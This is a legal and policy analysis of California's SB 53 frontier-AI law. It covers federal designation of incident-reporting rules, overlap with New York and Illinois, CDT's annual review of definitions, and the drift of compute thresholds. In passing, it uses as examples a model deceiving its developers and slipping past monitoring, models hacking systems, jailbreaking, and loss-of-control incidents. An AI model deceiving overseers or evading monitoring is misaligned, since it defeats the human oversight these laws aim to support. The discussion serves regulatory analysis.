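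The filing period is shorter than California's, but it starts later. A company has four business days from when it determines that an incident is material. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives the period as four days, without specifying business days. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If a company needs 20 days to decide that a theft of weights is material and files four business days later, its report comes at least nine days after California's would have been due. Companies must not delay the decision unreasonably, but the rule sets no fixed deadline for it.

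Materiality also does not correspond to danger. A deceptive model that slipped past its developer's monitoring might alarm safety researchers without affecting the company's finances, while a theft of customer records might cost a company a great deal and endanger nobody's life. The SEC filing's one advantage for California over a report to CISA is that it is public, so OES could read it.

Defence contractors must also report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, as Mondaq notes. That rule has the same defect as CIRCIA, because it covers attacks on a contractor's computer systems, and most types of critical safety incident under SB 53 can happen without such an attack.

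### Federal guidance and agreements on AI

CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, works on the relevant subject, evaluating AI models and developing voluntary standards for them. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which the government evaluates their models before release.

A promise to submit a model for testing is not a standard for reporting incidents, however dangerous the capabilities being tested. An evaluation can show that a model is able to help with a chemical weapon, but not what happened when a user asked for that help six months later. If an agreement also required the company to report incidents, its form would still be an obstacle, because an agreement with one company is probably not a guidance document.

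SB 53 does not define "guidance document", so it is unclear what counts as one. If CAISI published standard terms that any developer could follow, OES could reasonably treat them as guidance. The existing agreements would not become guidance just because several companies had signed similar ones.

Published CAISI guidance would qualify in form, so designation would depend on its content. A manual on testing models for their ability to assist in a biological attack would meet the purpose condition but fail the reporting condition, because it would cover how to run a test, not when to report an accident. OES could designate CAISI guidance only if it covered events like the four in California's law, set a reporting deadline of about 15 days or less, and addressed urgent danger to life.

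CAISI could write such a document without an act of Congress, and it would not need to be binding, since SB 53 accepts voluntary guidance. Guidance is therefore the quickest way to create something OES could designate. New legislation is the other obvious source, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes incident reporting provisions.

The federal government has another voluntary arrangement, but its terms are hard to judge. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). On September 9 a coalition objected to a confidential process and asked him to publish the framework behind the order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A month earlier,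 Tucker had reported that the administration and AI companies were working on "secret safety measures" (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

Secrecy alone makes a federal framework unsuitable for designation. OES would have to show in a public rulemaking that the federal standards matched California's, but nobody could check the comparison. Developers outside the arrangement would not know what they were opting into, and the Attorney General could not enforce terms he could not read. Publishing the framework would solve these problems, but a procedure for reviewing models before release would still need an incident reporting standard to qualify.

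### The White House Accord

The Accord is a single page, signed by Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

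- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

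The Accord's purpose is closer to what SB 53 requires than that of either cybersecurity rule. SB 53 was written to address dangers that include biological and chemical threats and models that hack. A court might well accept that the signers intended to mitigate catastrophic risk, although they did not use the term or adopt California's thresholds for casualties and damage.

The Accord has no standard for reporting incidents to any public authority. Suppose a company's monitoring catches a model deceiving its developers in a way that meets SB 53's definition of an incident. Under the Accord, the internal team would fix the problem, the outside auditor might examine the failure, and the board committee would receive a report. The company could do all of that in good faith without telling any government, whereas SB 53 requires it to tell OES within 15 days.

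The Accord's form is a second obstacle. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a law and neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a single method of testing. Its operative sentences are promises by the signers about their own conduct, which makes it closer to a joint pledge than to advice from an agency. It could still be called a guidance document, since the President signed it and it describes good practice for companies that train frontier models.

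This could change, because the companies agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices. If they wrote a common procedure for reporting incidents, a federal agency would have to adopt it as its own before OES could designate it, because SB 53 lets OES designate only federal texts. The Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

OES could not solve the problem by combining CIRCIA's reporting deadline with the Accord's focus on catastrophe. Subdivision (h), as Counsel Stack reproduces it, allows the office to designate "one or more" federal texts that "meet all of the following conditions", but each condition refers to "the law, regulation, or guidance document" in the singular. The natural reading is that each designated text must satisfy both conditions by itself. Combining the texts would not help in the biological weapon case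 anyway, because neither requires a report of it.

### What New York and Illinois could do

A frontier developer may owe reports outside California. New York has the RAISE Act, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. He says New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds mandatory independent third-party audits. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

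An OES designation excuses a developer only from California's reporting section, so it does not by itself apply in New York or Illinois, even though the three states share definitions. A developer could file a federal report in place of a New York or Illinois one only if that state's law allowed it or federal law preempted the state's rule.

Two states with identical clauses could reach different decisions about the same federal rule. California compares the federal standard with the standards "required by this section", and the same words in a New York law would refer to New York's section. Suppose New York requires reports within 72 hours, as the version of the RAISE Act that California's legislative analysts examined did, and a future federal rule allows ten days. That deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's, so both states could apply the test correctly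 and OES would designate the rule while New York refused it.

A developer that discovered an incident on May 1 would then face these deadlines, if the federal rule were binding and the incident fell under all three laws:

| Choice by the states | Report to New York | Report to the federal agency | Report to California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accepts the federal rule | May 4 | May 11 | May 16 |
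| Only California accepts it, and the developer opts in | May 4 | May 11 | None |
| Both accept it, and the developer opts in | None | May 11 | None |

The developer in the middle row would save very little work by opting in, because it must still establish the facts by May 4, and a short notice to OES would then take hardly any extra work. Opting in would also bring its deadline under California law forward from May 16 to May 11.

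In that situation, New York would receive an early report and OES might receive none, although many leading developers have their headquarters in California. OES could ask New York for a copy, but SB 53 gives it no right to one. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the RAISE Act applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. If an incident involved a model still confined to a laboratory in California, New York might have no report to share.

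If Illinois kept its own reporting rule while the other two states accepted the federal one, the developer would still have to prepare a state report. More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with the three enacted laws. Each state that requires its own report reduces what a developer gains from a designation in California. OES would therefore cut more duplicate work by agreeing with its counterparts on a single federal text, and on how they would all receive copies of the reports, than by designating a text on its own.

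## How the annual review of definitions works

Section 22757.14(a) to (c) requires the California Department of Technology (CDT) to review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but only the Legislature can change them. These definitions determine whether a developer has any duties under SB 53, so a change to them would affect every part of the law. A designation by OES, by contrast, would change only where a developer sends its incident reports.

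### What CDT must review

By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, CDT must assess recent evidence and recommend "whether and how to update" the definitions, in the wording that Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces. CDT may conclude that nothing needs to change, but it must still report to the Legislature. The statute gives each definition an aim:

- "frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development;
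- "frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models who are themselves at that frontier;
- "large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers.

These aims concern how advanced a model is and how much money its developer has, not how dangerous the model is. A model behind the frontier can still be risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below SB 53's compute threshold. Federal testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CDT could describe such a problem in its report, because it must consider evidence relevant to the act's purposes. It would find it harder to recommend a definition of "frontier model" that covered models well behind the frontier.

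The review also leaves out the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The Governor of California (2025) described it on signing day as yearly advice on "appropriate updates to the law", which makes it sound broader than it is. When the break-in at Hugging Face showed how little the incident definition covered, Newsom had to start a separate process. In an executive order on September 18, 2026, he asked for recommendations on extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents like that one, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

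### The five factors and where they conflict

Subdivision (b) lists what CDT must take into account:

1. similar thresholds in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations for managing catastrophic risk;
2. input from academics, industry, the open-source community, government bodies and other stakeholders;
3. how far a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether the act will cover them as a frontier developer or large frontier developer;
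4. how complex it is to determine whether the act covers a person or model;
5. whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three closely resemble the criteria in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Newsom's working group, which compares thresholds by "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability". Comparing the two tests in SB 53 with a possible alternative shows that no single test does well on all three.

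| Test | Can a developer know early? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, because developers plan how much to use | Fairly, although later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count | Only by estimate, unless the developer publishes a figure |
| Revenue in the preceding year | Usually | Yes, once it is clear which companies are affiliates | Easily for public companies, less so for private ones |
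| Results on tests of dangerous capabilities | No, because there must be a model to test | No, because someone must choose the tests and the pass mark | Yes, if outsiders have access to the model |

A capability test would track danger more closely than a compute count, but a developer could not be sure of the result until it had trained the model. If the act used only a capability test, it might not apply until the model existed, perhaps after months of internal use. The act now applies from the start of training.

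Compute gives earlier but imperfect notice. A developer that plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and then decides to add 2 × 10^25 becomes a frontier developer only when it changes its plan. Outsiders might never learn of the change, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute.

Simplicity can also conflict with the interests of stakeholders whom CDT must consult. The current definition of "frontier developer" covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, a university group that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large open-weight model is not a frontier developer, because it has not itself used that much compute. A definition covering anyone who modifies a frontier model would be shorter, but it would also cover much of the open-source community.

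The act does not rank the factors, and it phrases the last three as aims. CDT should seek earlier and simpler determinations "if possible", so it may recommend a more complicated test if it can justify one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis confirms that CDT may propose criteria based on a model's capabilities, not only new compute and revenue thresholds.

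*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, by Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, advised California to choose definitions that track risk, resist circumvention, are clear and remain flexible. The five factors cover clarity at some length but do not mention circumvention, and they mention catastrophic risk only in connection with other governments' thresholds. CDT could still consider circumvention and catastrophic risk under its general duty to assess relevant evidence. If it relied only on the five factors, however, it might recommend an easily evaded test because it was easy to apply.

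### The duty to align with federal definitions

Under the first factor, CDT "shall align" with a definition in a federal statute or regulation, but only "to the extent that it is consistent with the purposes of this chapter". CDT must also consider similar thresholds in federal guidance and international standards, but it need not align with them. A threshold in a voluntary federal manual would therefore carry less weight here than under the deference clause, which lets OES designate guidance documents.

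CDT appears to have no federal definition to align with yet. CSIS identifies the Trump administration's main AI policy documents as a July 2025 action plan, a December 2025 executive order and legislative recommendations from March 2026. None of these is a statute or an agency regulation.

If Congress adopted a definition, CDT would initially judge whether it was consistent with SB 53's purposes. The act gives OES, the Attorney General and federal agencies no say in that judgement. A court could probably order CDT to file an overdue report, but it would be less likely to overrule CDT's view of what the purposes require, especially since the recommendation alone changes nobody's obligations. The Legislature could accept, reject or ignore CDT's view, and CDT's duty to align does not prevent a later Legislature from choosing a different definition.

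Suppose a federal statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 operations. If leading developers were training their models with several times that amount, CDT could recommend the federal threshold and SB 53 would still cover the most advanced models. If their best models were trained with only 3 × 10^26 operations, adopting the federal threshold would remove all of them from SB 53, and nobody would have to publish a frontier AI framework or report an incident. CDT would then have a strong case that adopting the threshold was inconsistent with the act's purposes.

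The words "to the extent" also allow partial alignment. In the second case, CDT could recommend keeping California's threshold at 10^26 but counting operations by the federal method, so that developers would not have to keep two tallies. A federal definition written for another purpose might contain even less that California could use. For example, a consumer protection law that defined large AI companies by their number of users would do little to identify models at the technical frontier.

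This clause could weaken SB 53 much more than the deference clause. The alignment duty has no equivalence test, and a narrower definition would release developers from the whole act, not just from incident reporting. The safeguards are CDT's judgement about consistency and the requirement that a bill be passed to change the definition.

### How the Attorney General lost the power to update

SB 53 originally gave the review legal force. The committee's July 2025 analysis describes a version in which the 10^26 threshold would have defined a "large developer" only until January 1, 2027. From that date, the Attorney General would have set the definition by regulation and updated it annually. If he had not adopted a regulation in time, the original definition would have stayed in effect until he did.

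That draft already contained the five factors, but it required the Attorney General only to take federal and international thresholds into account, not to align with federal definitions. Legislators therefore added the alignment duty between July and September, probably in the September 5 amendments.

If the Attorney General found that less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal for managing it. He could not add those developers to the definition without new legislation. This would have dealt with the problem DeepSeek illustrates by requiring the state to address it while leaving the decision to the Legislature. Section 22757.14 contains neither the duty to report nor the limit on adding developers.

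The September amendments removed the Attorney General's power. Senator Wiener told colleagues at a hearing, according to a transcript on CalMatters, that the Attorney General would "no longer have the authority to issue regulations" and that CDT would instead produce an annual report recommending changes. The committee's September analysis accurately describes CDT's role as "advisory authority". CDT cannot adopt a definition provisionally, and the Legislature need not hold a hearing or vote on its recommendations. If the Legislature does nothing, the existing definitions stay in force.

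CDT has no authority to regulate under SB 53, although Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) says the act grants it "broader regulatory authority" than New York's bill provided. The bodies that implement SB 53 also can't choose which companies it covers. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* nonetheless lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California makes at the start of implementation.

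### Updating powers in other laws

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have let the executive branch change its scope. One version gave the job to a new Frontier Model Division, which would have issued regulations updating the scope by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. A later version, summarised by LegiPlex, moved the duty to the Government Operations Agency, which includes CDT, and kept a Board of Frontier Models. The agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million training cost that a model also had to exceed to be covered.

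The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend the threshold as the technology changes. The Commission does this by delegated act, a binding measure adopted under powers granted in legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the measure by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

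The Commission can also treat an individual model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. According to the working group's report, which the September analysis quotes, Annex XIII of the AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's size, training data, cost, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the numerical threshold misses. SB 53 does not let any California state body bring an individual model within the act.

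| Law or draft | Who updates the definition | What the update does | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, late version (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Changes the law by regulation | Fixed $100 million cost test |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Changes the law by regulation | No adding smaller or less advanced developers without new legislation |
| SB 53 as enacted | CDT | Advises the Legislature | Legislature must pass a bill |
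| EU AI Act | European Commission | Changes the law by delegated act | Parliament or Council can object |

It is less clear whether New York and Illinois let an agency change their definitions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as subjects that the three states' laws share, but this doesn't mean that agencies in all three states can update definitions. New York's new oversight office would be an obvious choice for that role.

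The two states' definitions currently overlap, but they could diverge if only one state can change them by regulation. If New York lowered its compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations by regulation while California still needed a statute, a company with a model trained on 7 × 10^25 operations could have duties in New York but not in California. CDT could use New York's experience as evidence, but its duty to align applies only to federal definitions.

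### The case for and against giving an agency the power

The argument for delegation is that a number written into a statute may stop matching the models it was meant to cover. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) warned California that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". The working group went further and asked for ways to change the metric itself as well as its value. A yearly report identifies when a change is needed, but it doesn't let California make the change any faster.

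Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that improving efficiency will require updates to the law "time and time again". It also questions whether CDT, which it wrongly describes as newly created, can keep up. CDT ordinarily oversees the state's information technology projects, so it may need outside help to judge developments in frontier AI. Giving CDT the power to change the definitions itself would not fix that problem, and would make its mistakes more serious.

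When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that a framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but he then signed SB 53, which requires yearly advice instead of the yearly regulations SB 1047 would have required. His complaint, though, was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and its agency could not have brought in cheap ones no matter how often it updated the compute threshold.

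One argument against delegation is that choosing whom to regulate is a basic political decision, especially when large frontier developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A startup could gain new duties between 2026 and 2027 without any legislator having voted for them. The July draft's limit on adding smaller developers and its list of factors partly answered this objection, but the draft still let the Attorney General change which companies counted as the leading ones.

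The Attorney General was also an odd choice because he enforces SB 53. Under the draft, he would have decided whom the act covered and could then have sued them. A regulation would have required public comment and outside legal review, which would have reduced that concern but not removed it. A technical agency with no power to sue would have been an easier choice to defend.

A narrower delegation could have addressed much of the opposition. The Legislature could have let CDT move the compute threshold within a fixed range, such as 5 × 10^25 to 10^27, while keeping control over the kind of test and the revenue figure. That would have allowed routine corrections without giving an agency the power to rewrite the act. But the most important update may be a different kind of test, which would still have required a bill.

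### The first review

The California Department of Technology (CDT) collected views for its first report through an online form, with a heading for each of the three definitions and space for optional comments. Anyone could respond, but CDT said it would review only input submitted through the form before June 1, 2026. It also planned information sessions on how to submit input and offered a mailing list for updates.

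CDT's privacy notice allows it to publish every response with the name of the person or organisation that sent it. The form also told respondents not to include confidential or proprietary information. These rules make the consultation easier to scrutinise, but they limit what CDT can learn from developers, who may regard the compute used for an unreleased model as a trade secret. SB 53 gives CDT no power to demand such figures. CDT could learn something from incident reports, which OES may share with relevant state departments, but there may be few reports.

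CDT appears not to have published the submissions. Searches in December 2026 found none, so it is not yet clear which companies asked for a higher threshold, which academics wanted a capability test, or whether anyone raised the position of open-weight developers. Publishing the submissions with the report would let legislators see which arguments CDT accepted and which it did not.

The report does not appear to have reached the Legislature either, but it is not yet late. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives January 1, 2027, as the first due date and showed no filing on August 7, 2026. News searches in December found no sign of a later filing.

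CDT's input form closed about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in in July, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so people who used the form could not have commented on either. CDT can still take both into account because it must assess recent evidence.

A separate review has moved faster. Newsom's September order gave a group of experts two months to make recommendations, which the state published on November 18. They include mandatory independent testing, a state power to order emergency shutdowns and baseline standards for "all AI companies", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Read literally, the last recommendation would cover many companies outside the developer definitions that CDT reviews. The experts also want to cut the ordinary deadline for incident reports from 15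 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

These recommendations also need legislation, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has pledged to move quickly on them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A bill to enact them could also include any new definitions CDT recommended, so legislators may be more likely to use CDT's first report than a routine annual one.

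### From a recommendation to a new definition

Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, 2026, without waiting for CDT's report. They could also introduce a bill on another part of SB 53 and amend it once the report arrives.

An ordinary bill can take almost a year from introduction to taking effect, as SB 53 did. LegiScan records its introduction on January 7, 2025, and its first committee approval on March 25. Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A bill on the definitions that followed the same schedule in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028.

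An urgency bill is quicker because it takes effect as soon as it becomes law. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2025) lists an example from 2009, an unrelated act on tobacco settlement money that was also numbered SB 53. The California Constitution requires an urgency bill to state why it is immediately necessary for public peace, health or safety, and to win two-thirds of each house, which is 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The 2025 SB 53 received 59 votes in the Assembly and 29 in the Senate on final passage, which would have been enough.

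The timetables might look like this, with invented dates for the steps between the report and the new definition:

| Step | Ordinary bill | Urgency bill |
|---|---|---|
| CDT reports to the Legislature | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| A member introduces a bill | January 11, 2027 | January 11, 2027 |
| Both houses pass it | September 10, 2027 | May 20, 2027 |
| The Governor signs it | October 1, 2027 | June 1, 2027 |
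| The new definition takes effect | January 1, 2028 | June 1, 2027 |

The urgency bill saves seven months, but supporters would have to explain why a change in coverage could not wait. That would be easier after an incident involving a developer the act did not cover than after a report of gradual change in the technology. A proposal to raise the threshold would be especially hard to present as an emergency, because it would release developers from their duties.

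Under the July 2025 draft, a new definition could have been in force on January 1, 2027, the day CDT's advice is now due. Legislators gave up that timetable, and a new definition passed through an ordinary bill would take effect a year later.

If a new definition takes effect in January 2028, 19 months will have passed since CDT stopped accepting input. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate Reason gives, a model that needed 10^26 operations in June 2026 would need only about 4.4 × 10^25 by then. CDT could allow for this by recommending a definition suited to the date it is likely to take effect, or a schedule of future changes that the Legislature could enact in a single bill.

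If the Legislature did not act in the 2027 session, an ordinary bill passed in 2028 would normally take effect in January 2029. The 2026 session ended on August 31, and the Governor had until September 30 to sign bills, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The 2028 calendar should be similar. By the end of the 2028 session, CDT would have filed its second report and would be preparing its third, and the 10^26 threshold would still be in force.

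## Why a compute threshold goes out of date and what could replace it

If the Legislature did not change the definitions through 2028, California would still be using a compute threshold that President Biden adopted in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 called for reports to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 uses the same figure and phrase. According to CSIS, the same order inspired the high compute thresholds in other American bills.

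Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to write a technical definition and keep it up to date. The 10^26 threshold applied only until she wrote it. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Eight months later, SB 53 adopted the temporary 10^26 threshold but left out the biological one and gave no agency the power to change the number.

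SB 53 covers only foundation models, and a model that only analyses DNA is probably too specialised to be one, so the lack of a biological threshold matters less than it might seem. But a general scientific model trained with 10^24 operations would fall outside the act even if it were very good at designing viruses.

### How to estimate training compute

A dense model uses all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on every token, which is a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. The usual estimate for such a model is:

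training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13), or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, so the model is 2% over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the model would not count as a frontier model.

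Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is a useful check on the formula because Meta published both the inputs and the total compute. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta reported.

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the compute estimate has to count only the active ones. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active at a time, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times the correct figure.

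Outsiders who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. If a developer runs 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above SB 53's threshold of 10^26. If the chips achieve only 35%, the total is 9.1 × 10^25, which is below it. An outsider could therefore know how many chips the developer used and for how long, and still not know whether SB 53 covered the model.

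Neither method automatically includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts. In this stage, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to favour the successful ones. Both the attempts and the adjustments use computing power. Since the act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, the natural reading includes both. It is less clear whether a developer must also count the operations of a separate model that scores the attempts.

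### Two kinds of drift

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold growth, a developer whose largest training run used 10^25 operations in 2025 would use 4 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.6 × 10^26 in 2027, which would make it a frontier developer.

Falling prices have a similar effect. The 60-day run above takes 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $49 million after three years. A startup might then cross a threshold that only a few of the richest companies could reach when Biden chose it.

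Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in October 2025 that a "few" models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and searches in December 2026 found no newer count. The number has probably grown, but developers don't have to register with the state, so nobody outside the companies can give an exact figure.

Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Reason Foundation points out that a fixed threshold will then miss powerful new models while still covering older, inefficient ones. How quickly this happens depends on the rate of improvement, and estimates of that rate vary widely:

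| Rate of improvement | Reduction over two years | Operations needed to match a model that takes 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months (Reason Foundation's figure) | 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times a year | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times a year | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^24 |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The middle rate in the table is close to this central estimate. The paper's range is five to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. The fastest and slowest rates in the table both fall slightly outside that range.

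Ho and colleagues measured how well models released up to 2023 predict text. The compute needed for hacking or biological skills could fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for text prediction. Their estimate also leaves out much of what developers now do after initial training, such as reinforcement learning. CDT could reasonably use a factor of 3 per year for planning, but it should not treat the figure as a forecast of when a particular dangerous skill will require less compute than the threshold.

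A newer and better model can take less training compute than an older one. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. The comparison is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published totals for either model. Epoch also expected training compute to grow again in later models, so this is not evidence of a lasting decline.

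Most of SB 53's duties concern particular models, so it matters whether each model exceeds the threshold. OpenAI would remain a frontier developer after training one model above 10^26 operations. But if its next model used 8 × 10^25, OpenAI would not have to publish a transparency report for it or report an incident involving only that model. An earlier version of the bill covered some foundation models below the threshold, but the Legislature removed that coverage in the September 2025 amendments.

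The two trends give CDT reasons to change the threshold in opposite directions. If it followed the largest training runs, and those grew fourfold a year, it would rise from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations in two years. If it followed a fixed level of capability, and algorithms improved threefold a year, it would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same period, making the higher threshold 144 times the lower one.

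The higher figure fits CDT's instructions better, since the definition of "frontier model" is meant to apply to models at the frontier. The lower one better addresses the danger, because a model that could help build a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, even if many better models existed by then. In finding (n) of the bill, which AGORA reproduces, the Legislature recognised that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

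### What the count misses

SB 53 rightly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold. If it counted only the initial training run, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving work into later stages. Other techniques are harder to fit into the definition.

The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can learn much of what the teacher does with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and the student takes 2 × 10^25. The statute, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, counts compute used for modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The student has its own parameters, so it is probably a new model. In that case the teacher's compute would not count toward the student's total, and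 the student would fall below the threshold.

If one company trained both the teacher and the student model, it is already a frontier developer, so the gap affects only its duties for the student. If a second company distilled the student from the first company's public product, the second company may have no duties.

CDT could recommend adding the teacher's operations to the student's, but that would cover too many models. A model small enough to run on a phone, trained with 10^22 operations on the teacher's answers, would count as a frontier model. It would be more sensible to add only the operations the teacher used to produce those answers, though a company that distilled from someone else's product would have to guess that number.

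It is also unclear whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training examples written by a model. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^25 operations generating examples and 7 × 10^25 training on them. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but the training run alone is below it. Under the act, the count "shall include" the original run and later modifications, which leaves room to argue that generating the data also counts. A developer could argue equally well that generating data, like buying books, is not part of training. CDT could resolve this by recommending a rule on what to count, without changing the threshold number.

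The definition doesn't count the compute a model uses when it runs. A developer can improve a finished model's results without adding training compute by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem a thousand times and keeping the best attempt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the shift towards using more compute at this stage as one reason to doubt training compute thresholds, along with the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data.

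Newsom's expert group has proposed that developers disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. A company could use a large amount of compute running models that write code and test ideas for future models, and SB 53 wouldn't count that compute unless it was part of training. The disclosure would give CDT figures that the current law doesn't provide, but it wouldn't change which developers are covered.

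### What could replace the number

The simplest change is to lower the threshold. A threshold of 10^25 operations would match the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it would cover Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek V3. Covering V3 would require a threshold of about 3 × 10^24, which would also bring in many models that nobody considers dangerous.

Lowering the compute threshold would burden smaller companies less than it might appear, because SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large frontier developers. A startup with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. It would not need a frontier AI framework or face penalties under the act.

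An indexed threshold would change on a schedule set in the statute. If it fell by a factor of three each year from 10^26 in 2027, it would be about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029. Developers could plan years ahead, and California would not need a new bill for every adjustment. But the Legislature would have to decide in advance whether to lower the threshold as a given capability takes less compute to reach, or raise it as training runs get larger. If it chose the wrong rate, the error would grow each year.

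Capability tests are a more direct measure of the dangers the law addresses than training compute is. A tester could measure whether a model finds serious software vulnerabilities or gives useful help with a pathogen, and the act could cover models that score above a set mark. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares this to the federal limit on lead in children's products, which relies on laboratory tests. AI researchers, unlike chemists testing for lead, don't yet agree on how to measure these skills.

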